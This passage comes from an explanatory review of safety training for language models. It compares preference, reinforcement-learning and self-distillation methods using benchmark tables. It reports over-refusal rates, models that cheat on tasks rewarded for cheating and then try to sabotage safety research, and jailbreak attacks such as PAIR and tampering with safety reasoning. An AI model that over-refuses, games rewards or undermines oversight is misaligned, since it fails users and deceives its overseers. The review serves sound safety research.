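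Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on only the standard mixture, using the same amount of computation. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

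Two further runs controlled for overlap between the domains. In one, the researchers left out all conversations on health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations, including some with criteria written by doctors. In the other, they used only health conversations, and the model beat its baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general misalignment evaluation rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance.

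The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training teaches only what good answers look like in the training domain, since a well-phrased medical caveat does not help with a coding task. It does not prove that the model can handle every new risk. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training data, such as honesty, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. If they are right, training should transfer well to new cases that call for a trained trait, but poorly to cases that call for something else, such as knowing that a leave list is confidential.

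Another control kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait rewards improved results on seven. The gains therefore came from what the judge rewarded rather than from the prompts alone.

The study compares kinds of reinforcement learning only with each other, not with SFT, DPO or ORPO, so it can't show that the gains need online training. A developer could test this by sampling several answers to each conversation, grading them with the same criteria, and training a model with ORPO on the best and worst answers. If that model generalised equally well, the gains would be due to the criteria and the conversations.

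Greater caution explains some, but not all, of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This comparison is imperfect because it excludes prompts that only one of the models refused.

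The training also made it harder to get the model to behave badly. An instruction to act like a bad medical adviser cut the standard model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but cut the trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The trained model also kept more of its alignment after the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. In that test, though, the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with the traits.

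### What a flawed reward teaches

Online training amplifies errors in the reward signal. Suppose the office assistant produces four responses to the request about the leave list. In two, it sends the list with a courteous note, and a reward model that rewards politeness and task completion scores them 0.9. In the other two, it asks whether the supplier should have this file, and these score 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives the harmful emails an advantage of +1 and the careful replies −1.

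Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the score differences, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Once a reward model gives nearly all answers similarly high scores, small differences in tone can drive training as strongly as the difference between safe and harmful answers did earlier. If the scores for a prompt become exactly equal, training on that prompt stops, even if the answers still differ in ways the reward model doesn't detect.

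A judge can also be right about every training example and still teach the wrong rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The keyword rule and the privacy rule present the same problem. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't separate the two rules, because both earn full marks on all of them.

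Reinforcement learning can even cause misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that knew ways to cheat were trained in environments that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Training on a fixed set of answers makes this less likely, because the model can't discover a trick that isn't in the data.

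### When every sampled answer is unsafe

GRPO also fails when the judge is accurate but the model never writes a safe answer. Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. In half of the groups of eight answers to harmful prompts, all eight were unsafe, so the advantages were zero. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds with probability

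$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With $G=8$, this is 99% for $p=0.5$, 34% for $p=0.05$ and 8% for $p=0.01$. Training therefore corrects the model least often on the prompts where it most needs correction. PPO partly fixes this, because if its value model still predicts a reward of 0.3, all eight unsafe answers get an advantage of about −0.3. But the value model soon learns to predict zero, and making eight unsafe answers less likely doesn't show the model what a safe one looks like.

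Without a signal from the scores, only the terms that limit drift and encourage variety still act on the model. If all the answers within reach are unsafe, Chen and colleagues show that the best distribution is the reference model's, raised to a power $\alpha$ below 1 and rescaled:

$$\pi^*(y\mid q)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

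Here $q$ is the prompt, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights on staying close to the reference model and on variety. If the weights are equal, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and two unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25. The model's answers become more varied but no safer. In their experiments, the variety of unsafe answers to difficult prompts grew during training, while the share of unsafe answers stayed high.

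Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, adds a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt. Alongside the GRPO objective, training maximises the average log-probability of that answer's tokens. This is ORPO's imitation term with the sign reversed, and both methods give it a weight of 1. The reference answer works even when the model would almost never write it. Critics of ORPO blame this kind of copying for shallow safety, but here it gives training a direction that online training couldn't find by itself.

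Beacon also trains on the answers whose advantages differ most, uses a reward for harmless prompts that counts usefulness as well as safety, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts only. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on three tests and the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts refused, both for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest over-refusal |
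|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 4.5 | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 31.9 | 2.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 2.2 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2 | 1.9 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Beacon | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

GRPO beat DPO by about four points on the two harder tests, but with either method the model still answered roughly 30% of those prompts harmfully. Beacon did not get the best result on every test. On HarmBench, a DeepSeek-distilled model with 8 billion parameters gave slightly more harmful answers after Beacon training than after GRPO (20.9% against 18.8%), but it refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% after GRPO.

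It is less clear how much of Beacon's success comes from the imitation term. Without it, Beacon still had an average error of 4.7% across the four tests, compared with 1.9% for the full version and 15.5% for plain GRPO. When Chen and colleagues started from GRPO with filtered answers and added only the safe reference answers, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 24.3% to 49.7%. Over-refusal also rose, from 10.2% to 14.4%, and fell only once they added the two measures for harmless prompts. However, their figures for the version with only the reference answers added can't all be right, because they list an average error of 2.4%, while over-refusal of 14.4% on one of the four tests would alone add 3.6 percentage points to the average.

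The safe answers came from the training data of ThinkSafe, an SFT method that by itself beat plain GRPO on both Qwen3 models in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues didn't include ORPO, which also combines imitation and contrast, but offline. Running ORPO with ThinkSafe's answers as the chosen ones and the model's own unsafe answers as the rejected ones would show how much of Beacon's gain depends on sampling new answers after every update.

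## Supervised training on written reasons and on the model's own answers

ORPO's results on unfamiliar prompts may be due more to its training data than to its loss function. In the safety experiments described so far, ORPO was used to train models on short answers written by people or other models, with no reasons attached. Developers can keep supervised training but add written reasons to the answers, or train a model on answers it wrote itself.

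### Learning to reason from a safety policy

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 for its reasoning models, and other teams have since adapted it to smaller ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers label each training prompt with a kind of harm, such as privacy violation, and look up the written policy for that kind.
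2. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, reads the prompt and the policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Developers delete the policy from the example and use a reward model to filter out bad answers.
4. SFT trains the target model, the student, to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone.
5. Reinforcement learning, for instance with GRPO, trains the student further.

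For the question about the neighbour's illness, the teacher might write that the user wants medical information without the neighbour's consent and that the privacy policy rules this out, then suggest asking the neighbour. The policy is gone by step 4, so the student has to learn which rule applies. It then no longer needs a long policy in every prompt.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from seven teacher models. The training helped against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% on Llama-3.2-1B. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

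The students were also inconsistent. After answering a harmful prompt unsafely, a student often gave safe answers in more than half of eight further attempts at the same prompt. The trained and untrained versions of a student had more similar internal activations on unsafe answers than on safe ones, so Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe behaviour to the original model. But the training mostly taught refusals, so we would expect the two versions to differ most on refusals whatever caused the failures.

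They used the similarity to choose the least original-looking of eight answers. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% relative to a single answer, at a cost of 8% in mathematics scores and 11% in general knowledge. After GRPO, the same trick still cut attack success by 22% to 48%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the inconsistency. (These figures are noisy. Choosing an answer at random should change nothing, yet after GRPO it raised attack success on one test by 25%.)

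### What reasons add to the same answers

*SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest comparison of training with and without reasons. The researchers trained base models on 8,000 general examples and about 2,500 safety examples. One version learned only the answers, while the other also learned reasoning in which GPT-4o restated the request, checked it against safety policies and corrected any mistakes of its own.

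They then applied DPO to reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues had not tried. Using 580 harmful questions from BeaverTails, they first paired reasoning that led to a safe answer with reasoning that led to an unsafe one. For a second round, they had GPT-4o split the unsafe reasoning into steps and insert a reflection on safety that redirected it towards a safe answer. Reasoning that was redirected earlier counted as better. In the example of the neighbour's illness, reasoning that mentions the privacy problem before receptionists would count as better than reasoning that mentions it afterwards.

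The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak and on a fixed set of PAIR prompts, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, WildJailbreak | Llama, PAIR | Llama, XSTest | Qwen2-7B, WildJailbreak | Qwen, PAIR | Qwen, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 39.8 | 76.8 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 58.8 | 9.6 |
| SFT on answers, then DPO | 36.2 | 69.6 | 8.9 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 8.3 |
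| SFT on reasons and answers | 23.4 | 35.2 | 7.8 | 27.2 | 43.9 | 3.7 |
| Same, then DPO on whole reasoning | 17.4 | 33.4 | 6.7 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 4.4 |
| Same, then DPO on steps (SaRO) | 13.8 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

Adding reasons to SFT improved safety more than adding DPO without reasons. It also reduced over-refusal, so the models weren't safer just because they refused more. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with ORPO blocking more attacks than reasoning-augmented SFT, but their ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety examples. DPO on reasoning helped further. The last row can't show that the step-by-step comparisons caused the improvement, because those models also had an extra round of training.

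SaRO also had less effect than a large company's post-training. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B 4.0% of the time and PAIR prompts 6.0% of the time, though the model refused 15.9% of the harmless prompts.

### Listing harms first

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to list ways an answer could cause harm, explain the consequences and set limits for the answer before writing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training examples. After SFT, the researchers used GRPO with a reward that scored only the final answer, although each update also changed the reasoning that led to it.

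They scored answers to unethical requests in law, medicine and finance from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.12 |
| None, but told to list harms | 2.38 | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| SFT on plain answers | 2.49 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| SFT on plain answers, then GRPO | 2.17 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| SFT on harm lists and answers | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
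| SFT on harm lists and answers, then GRPO | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.22 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT on harm lists, which lowered the untrained models' scores by 0.93 to 1.67 points. GRPO then lowered them by a further 0.18 to 0.36. Without GRPO, SFT on harm lists did about as well as SFT on plain answers followed by GRPO. Prompting an untrained model to list harms worked about as well as SFT on plain answers, which suggests that these models already contained much of the necessary knowledge.

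The two kinds of SFT also differed in their final answers, however. The plain answers came from the original dataset, while Gemini's harm lists came with new answers, which may have been better. The harm scores also don't penalise refusing too much. On XSTest, the fully trained Qwen3-8B refused 36.1% of the harmless prompts. Adding a penalty for such refusals to the reward lowered this only to 32.0%, about the same rate as Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO models.

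### How ThinkSafe gets safe answers from an unsafe model

Reasons written by another model may suit a student badly. In January 2026, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, proposed having the student write them itself. The difficulty is that a model that needs safety training rarely writes a safe answer to a harmful prompt. Their solution was to tell it to:

1. For each harmful prompt, a frozen copy of the student also receives an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. It writes its reasoning and a refusal.
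2. For each harmless prompt, the copy answers without any extra instruction.
3. The classifier Llama-Guard-3 discards unsafe answers to both kinds of prompt.
4. The developers remove the instruction, and SFT trains the student on what remains.

Lee and colleagues justify this with a result about how far training has to move a model. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the original model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, writes an answer that passes the filter, and let $p^+_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be its distribution over only those answers. Any distribution $r$ that contains only passing answers satisfies

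$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term can't be negative, so the change is smallest when the model's own safe answers keep their original proportions. Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely 90% of the time, with refusal A 8% of the time and with refusal B 2% of the time. Its safe answers are 80% A and 20% B, and moving to that mixture is a change of $-\log 0.1=2.30$. If a teacher always wrote B, the change would be 3.91. The instruction to refuse may also distort the mixture, but if it produced equal amounts of A and B, the change would be only 2.53.

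A smaller change should do less damage to the model's other abilities, though it doesn't guarantee more safety. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek-distilled model became safer when trained on a Qwen model's answers than on its own. When the Qwen model was trained on the DeepSeek-distilled model's answers, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. The error rate in the table is the average of the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

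| Training | Error rate (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe, held close to the original on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe made the model safer than GRPO did in one-seventh of the time, including data generation, but with slightly lower reasoning accuracy. The comparison used only one very small model, and Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged whether answers were harmful. However, Chen and colleagues also found that ThinkSafe beat plain GRPO on two Qwen3 models. Because ThinkSafe uses SFT without any contrast term, these results suggest that supervised training is not the weakness.

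On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut the average error rate from 19.6% to 4.5%, and over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse, the error rate was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. That version kept a harmful prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe, so the model trained mostly on prompts it already handled well.

The method depends on the student already being able to recognise harm when told to refuse. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model with no safety training may lack this ability. ORPO usually starts from such a model, so it may need answers from another source at first.

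### Correcting the model while it writes

ThinkSafe's training answers come from the original model and stay fixed as the student changes, whereas on-policy self-distillation samples new answers throughout training. Fu, Yu and colleagues presented OPSA, the safety version of on-policy self-distillation, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* in May 2026.

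The student answers a prompt $x$ normally. A frozen copy then reads the student's text along with an extra instruction $c$, which favours refusal for harmful prompts and helpfulness for harmless ones. At each position, training moves the student's prediction towards the copy's. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

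Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 as its first word, and the instructed copy gives the reverse. The loss at that position is 1.76, and training raises the probability of "Sorry" even if the student never writes it. GRPO would provide no training signal from a group of answers that were all unsafe. If the two models give the same probabilities for the next word, the loss at that position is zero and doesn't change the student.

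This training helps only if the instruction gets the frozen copy to answer safely. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and measured how often each turned the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. When they tested three instructions on each of three models, the instructions that converted more answers also produced safer student models.

On five reasoning models, OPSA scored on average 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning accuracy. The gains were largest on small models. On Qwen3-8B, the safety score rose by only 0.3, and OPSA gave slightly more harmful answers than ThinkSafe (1.9% against 1.1%). Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to fresh answers, but OPSA also had a carefully chosen instruction and learned from the copy's full set of probabilities rather than from single words. Lee and colleagues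 used a plain instruction in their own version of self-distillation, which was only slightly safer than ThinkSafe and took 12 times as long.

OPSA was strongest against prefilled harmful openings, where it beat ThinkSafe on all five models and stopped every attempt on two. It did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five. The instructed copy and the original model differed most within the first ten tokens of the answer, which may be why OPSA helped more against prefilled openings than against PAIR.

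Later work applies the correction only where it is useful. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the copy's corrections get weaker as the student's text gets longer, and that much of the loss comes from differences in style. Its method trains on about 2% of the tokens, roughly halves the computation spent on sampling, and produces better safety and reasoning than training on every token.

### Repeating DPO or ORPO on fresh answers

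Preference training can also use the model's own answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form of DPO in which a preference model ranks several of the current model's answers to each prompt. The best and worst answers become a new pair, DPO trains the model on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) places this method between offline and online training. The model produces new answers at the start of each round, and these stay fixed until the next round. Developers can therefore generate them in large parallel batches, which is much more efficient than sampling during training.

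The most relevant safety result comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, repeated DPO on fresh answers ranked by a reward model reached about the same safety rate as PPO. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe also made DPO much safer, without any new sampling. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the model's win rate against its starting version on Safe-RLHF test prompts rose from 71.0% after the second round to 78.3% after the third, but win rates don't measure how many answers were harmful.

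*DREAM* (2025) also uses repeated DPO, on models that read images as well as text, and resamples the preference pairs to match the model as it changes. *SAFER* (2025) uses repeated DPO to shorten a model's safety reasoning, and mixes in safety pairs to preserve what the model learned.

These studies all ran repeated rounds of DPO, not ORPO. ORPO would be easy to repeat because it has no reference model to update, but its imitation term would train the model to copy its own best answers, even when none of them is safe. A model that answers a prompt safely 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of producing no safe answer in eight attempts. ORPO would then train it to write the "best" of eight harmful answers. Developers could drop pairs whose preferred answer is harmful, or use ThinkSafe's instruction to obtain a safe one.

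*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows in theory that many rounds of training with DPO or a related method can also make a model swing back and forth between policies, or lose nearly all variety in its answers, if the sampling and reference model are chosen carelessly.

### Can a model imitate reasons too?

Written reasons are more text to copy, so the charge against ORPO applies to them as well. For a prompt $x$, a reason $z$ and an answer $y$, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

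$$-\log P_\theta(z,y\mid x)=-\log P_\theta(z\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first part trains the model to write the reason, and the second trains it to answer after reading that reason. If every harmful prompt in the data leads to a refusal, the model can predict the refusal from the prompt alone. It could then learn to write good reasons but ignore them when it answers, and still fit the training data just as well.

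A control experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to this situation. They rewrote 23,063 InvThink training examples so that the reasoning listed positive goals instead of harms, and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each version. All 150 outputs checked followed the format the model had learned. Whether the reasoning listed goals or harms made no difference to the scores on either benchmark. Both models blocked every StrongREJECT attack, but they also refused 98% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The training answers were all refusals, so the models learned to reason in the required style and then refuse almost everything.

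The opposite failure also occurs. Pathmanathan and Huang found that many of their student models' unsafe answers still contained the kind of reasoning the models had been taught, so someone who read only the reasoning might think the training had worked.

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on reasons that quote safety rules teaches a model to associate recalling a rule with refusing. In their tests, training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 raised average over-refusal from 5.1% to 18.9%. They instead gave the model a tool for looking up rules when it judged them relevant. After SFT on examples of the tool's use, over-refusal was still 15.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts then lowered it to 4.3%, and 99.0% of answers to harmful prompts were safe.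 The improvement may be smaller on other tests, because the same classifier supplied the reward and scored the tests, and some of the harmless training prompts came from the project behind one of the tests.

There is also evidence that reasons do affect answers. SaRO compared models trained on the same answers with and without reasons, and those trained with reasons were much harder to attack. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, the average error of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, though on Qwen3-0.6B it fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. Both SaRO's result and the increase in error could be partly due to the model having more tokens to process the request before deciding, regardless of their content. Attacks that tamper with a model's safety reasoning, which Kim and colleagues cite but did not test on InvThink,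 are more direct evidence because they work by changing the content of the reasoning. They also mean that a model whose answers depend on its reasons is vulnerable to anyone who can write those reasons for it.

A direct test would keep the request fixed and swap the reasons. The office assistant could receive the request to send the medical-leave list to the supplier, followed by reasoning that correctly concludes that a delivery schedule is safe to share. If it still declines, something other than the written reason determines its answer. If it sends the list, the reason influences its answer, and the assistant has failed to check the reason against the file. Training data could teach the assistant both to use the written reason and to check it against the file by including near-identical requests with different reasons and answers, such as requests to send the same list to the supplier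 and to the personnel manager.

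## Risks that arise from new combinations of inputs and actions

The experiments described so far mostly used requests that are harmful in themselves, sometimes in disguise. In the request to send the medical-leave list to a supplier, the file, the recipient and the email tool are each familiar and harmless on their own, and the risk comes from combining them. Only one of the training experiments below that are relevant to such combinations included ORPO.

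### Why examples of single harmful requests don't settle the leave-list case

Imagine an assistant that rates a request by adding up a weight for each element in it:

$$s=c+w_{\mathrm{list}}\,a+w_{\mathrm{supplier}}\,b$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the request involves the leave list, $b$ is 1 if the email goes to a supplier, and the assistant declines when $s$ is above zero. Its training data contains ordinary emails, emails to the personnel department about the leave list, and emails to suppliers about deliveries. All of these are harmless, so training pushes $s$ below zero for each.

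With $c=-3$ and both weights at 0, all three kinds of harmless email score −3. The harmful request also scores −3, so the assistant sends the list. Weights of 2 would give the right decision, because the harmless emails would score −3, −1 and −1 and the harmful request would score +1. But training on the harmless emails favours weights of 0, because their total logistic loss on one email of each kind is 0.15, compared with 0.68 for weights of 2.

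Adding plainly harmful requests to the training data, such as one for a colleague's diagnosis, has limited benefit. These examples may raise the weight on the leave list, but if that weight alone triggers a refusal, the assistant will also refuse to send the list to the personnel department. To refuse only when the recipient is a supplier, it needs a positive weight on suppliers, but every email to a supplier in its training was harmless.

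A language model is far more flexible than this sum, and after pretraining it may well connect the list with the recipient unaided. But ORPO, DPO and GRPO all adjust a model only on the prompts in their training data, so developers have to test by experiment whether safety training on some combinations carries over to others. They can't train on every combination, since 50 kinds of file and 40 kinds of recipient already make 2,000 pairs.

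### A safe picture and a safe sentence

When a model reads both images and text, inputs that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. In one example, a photograph shows a chlorine disinfectant next to a toilet cleaner, and the text asks about using them together. A model that calculates the quantities to help the user could lead them to produce chlorine gas. In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such cases called SSUI (Safe-Semantics-but-Unsafe-Interpretation).

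The dataset began as about 25,000 safe images from public collections. One AI agent wrote a harmless text for an image and described how the two together could lead to harm, and another wrote out the reasoning that reveals the danger. Other agents removed text that repeated what the image showed and discarded any text that was unsafe by itself. After people revised the results, 4,779 examples remained, in 68 narrow categories of risk.

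Their training method, SRPO (safety-aware reasoning path optimisation), works in two stages:

1. At each step of a line of reasoning, the original model writes several continuations, until one reaches the safe answer and another doesn't. These two form a pair that shares all the earlier steps.
2. Training imitates SSUI's reference reasoning and, at each step, raises the good continuation above the bad one.

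With $\tau^*$ for the reference reasoning and $\tau_i^+$ and $\tau_i^-$ for the good and bad versions from step $i$, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(\tau^*)-\lambda k\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(\tau_i^+)-\log p_\theta(\tau_i^-)\big)$$

where $k$ scales the contrast and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The earlier steps cancel in the subtraction. If both versions begin by naming the two cleaners, and one goes on to chlorine gas while the other goes on to quantities, the contrast applies only from that point. Cai and colleagues cite ORPO for this term, but it uses plain log-probabilities without averaging over tokens, so it's closer to CPO.

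The table gives results for two models in per cent. Lower is better for attack success, and higher is better for the other two scores.

| Model | USBBench attack success | SafeBench attack success | MSSBench score | VLSBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.9 | 29.4 | 56.4 | 18.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with SRPO | 50.4 | 7.2 | 71.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.3 | 32.2 | 55.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SRPO | 42.4 | 7.5 | 73.9 | 67.4 |

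Other teams built these four benchmarks, so the improvement isn't confined to SSUI's own examples. Both models' refusal rates on USBBench also fell slightly, which suggests that the improvement didn't come just from refusing more often. However, more than 40% of the USBBench attacks still worked.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with ORPO, SFT and DPO. SRPO beat all three on every benchmark, with the clearest leads on the harder ones. SFT generally did worse than the methods that also learned from the model's own good and bad reasoning, even though SFT used the whole dataset, while DPO and ORPO used only the examples with both kinds. So learning from both good and bad reasoning seems to help with risks that arise from combinations. It is less clear why SRPO beat ORPO, because SRPO also compared continuations at every step, and the researchers had tuned its $\lambda$ on RSBench, their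 own benchmark and one of the six in the comparison.

The imitation term is unlikely to explain ORPO's lower scores here, because SRPO has one too. When Cai and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the results got worse both when the contrast was too weak and when it outweighed the reference reasoning. Like ORPO, the best method in this experiment combined imitation and contrast offline. Unlike the usual safety training with ORPO, it used written reasons and pairs that diverge at the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

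### Rewarding the right judgement of the combination

In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem with online training. They collected 3,000 image-instruction pairs and had GPT-5 rate the safety of the image, the text and the two together. They kept only clear-cut, confident ratings.

The model describes the image, then labels the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe. It refuses if it has labelled the combination unsafe, and otherwise answers. GRPO trains it on the reward

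$$R=F\left(0.5\,R_{\mathrm{tag}}+0.5\,R_{\mathrm{behaviour}}\right)$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if not. If the label for the combination is wrong, $R_{\mathrm{tag}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{behaviour}}$ are both 0. If the label is right, $R_{\mathrm{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right, and $R_{\mathrm{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model then refuses or answers as it should.

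The correct labels for the photograph of the cleaners are "safe" for the image, "safe" for the text and "unsafe" for the combination. A response with all three labels correct scores 1 if it refuses and 0.5 if it gives the quantities. A response that labels the combination "safe" but still refuses scores 0, so the model isn't rewarded for refusing by luck. This reward targets the judgement needed in the leave-list case.

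The program that computes the reward detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". This is a poor fit for an office assistant, because a reply like "Should the supplier really have this file?" contains no such word and would earn only half the reward of a stock refusal.

The SIUO benchmark pairs images and text that are each safe on their own. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's safety score on SIUO, over-refusal on MOSSBench, and average accuracy on five tests of general ability. All three measures run from 0 to 100.

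| Training | SIUO safety | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT on VLGuard | 90.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| SFT with safety reasoning | 88.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 94.3 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO beat both kinds of SFT on safety, and by a very wide margin on the other two measures. But training had clearly damaged the SFT models. The one trained on VLGuard, a set of safety instructions for image models, scored 5.6% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, down from 91.9% before that training. Rong and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting and to answers that no longer follow the required format. A better-tuned SFT run would probably have closed much of the gap.

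The SFT models also learned from different data, without GPT-5's ratings of each combination. Rong and colleagues didn't test DPO or ORPO. Training with ORPO on responses ranked by the same reward would show whether the gains came from the ratings of combinations or from online training.

### Removing risky relations from a prompt

*WALKSAFE*, by Pan, Tian and colleagues, represents each text prompt as a graph, with points for the things it mentions and lines for the relations between them. In one example, the statements are that someone is consulting about hydrogen and that hydrogen is explosive. Each is harmless alone, but together they may suggest a plan to build a bomb.

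The method doesn't generate new dangerous combinations. It takes existing harmful prompts and strips out their riskiest relations:

1. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the relations from every prompt, and a toxicity classifier gives each relation $e$ a risk score $r_e$ between 0 and 1.
2. A program takes random walks over the graph, following each line with probability $1-r_e$, and counts how often it uses each line.
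3. It removes the line with the highest product of frequency and risk. It repeats this until the prompt's average product falls below a set fraction of the average for all prompts.
4. The remaining relations become a cleaned prompt, which DeepSeek-R1 answers.

SFT then teaches the model to carry out these steps itself. In the last stage, a variant of GRPO called Bi-GRPO compares answers to the original prompt with answers to the cleaned one.

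The walks capture combination risk less well than the hydrogen example suggests, because the classifier scores each relation in isolation. A toxicity classifier would score both "The assistant sends the leave list" and "the supplier receives it" near zero. The walks change how much weight each score gets, but nothing in the formula raises the risk of two relations because they are dangerous together.

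Bi-GRPO's formula has a similar gap. For each answer to the cleaned prompt, it calculates how much higher the reward is than for one answer to the original prompt, subtracts the average of these differences, and divides by their standard deviation. If the cleaned prompt's answers all score exactly 2 points higher, every difference equals the average and this comparison contributes nothing. Subtracting the average therefore removes the difference between the two prompts that the method is meant to reward.

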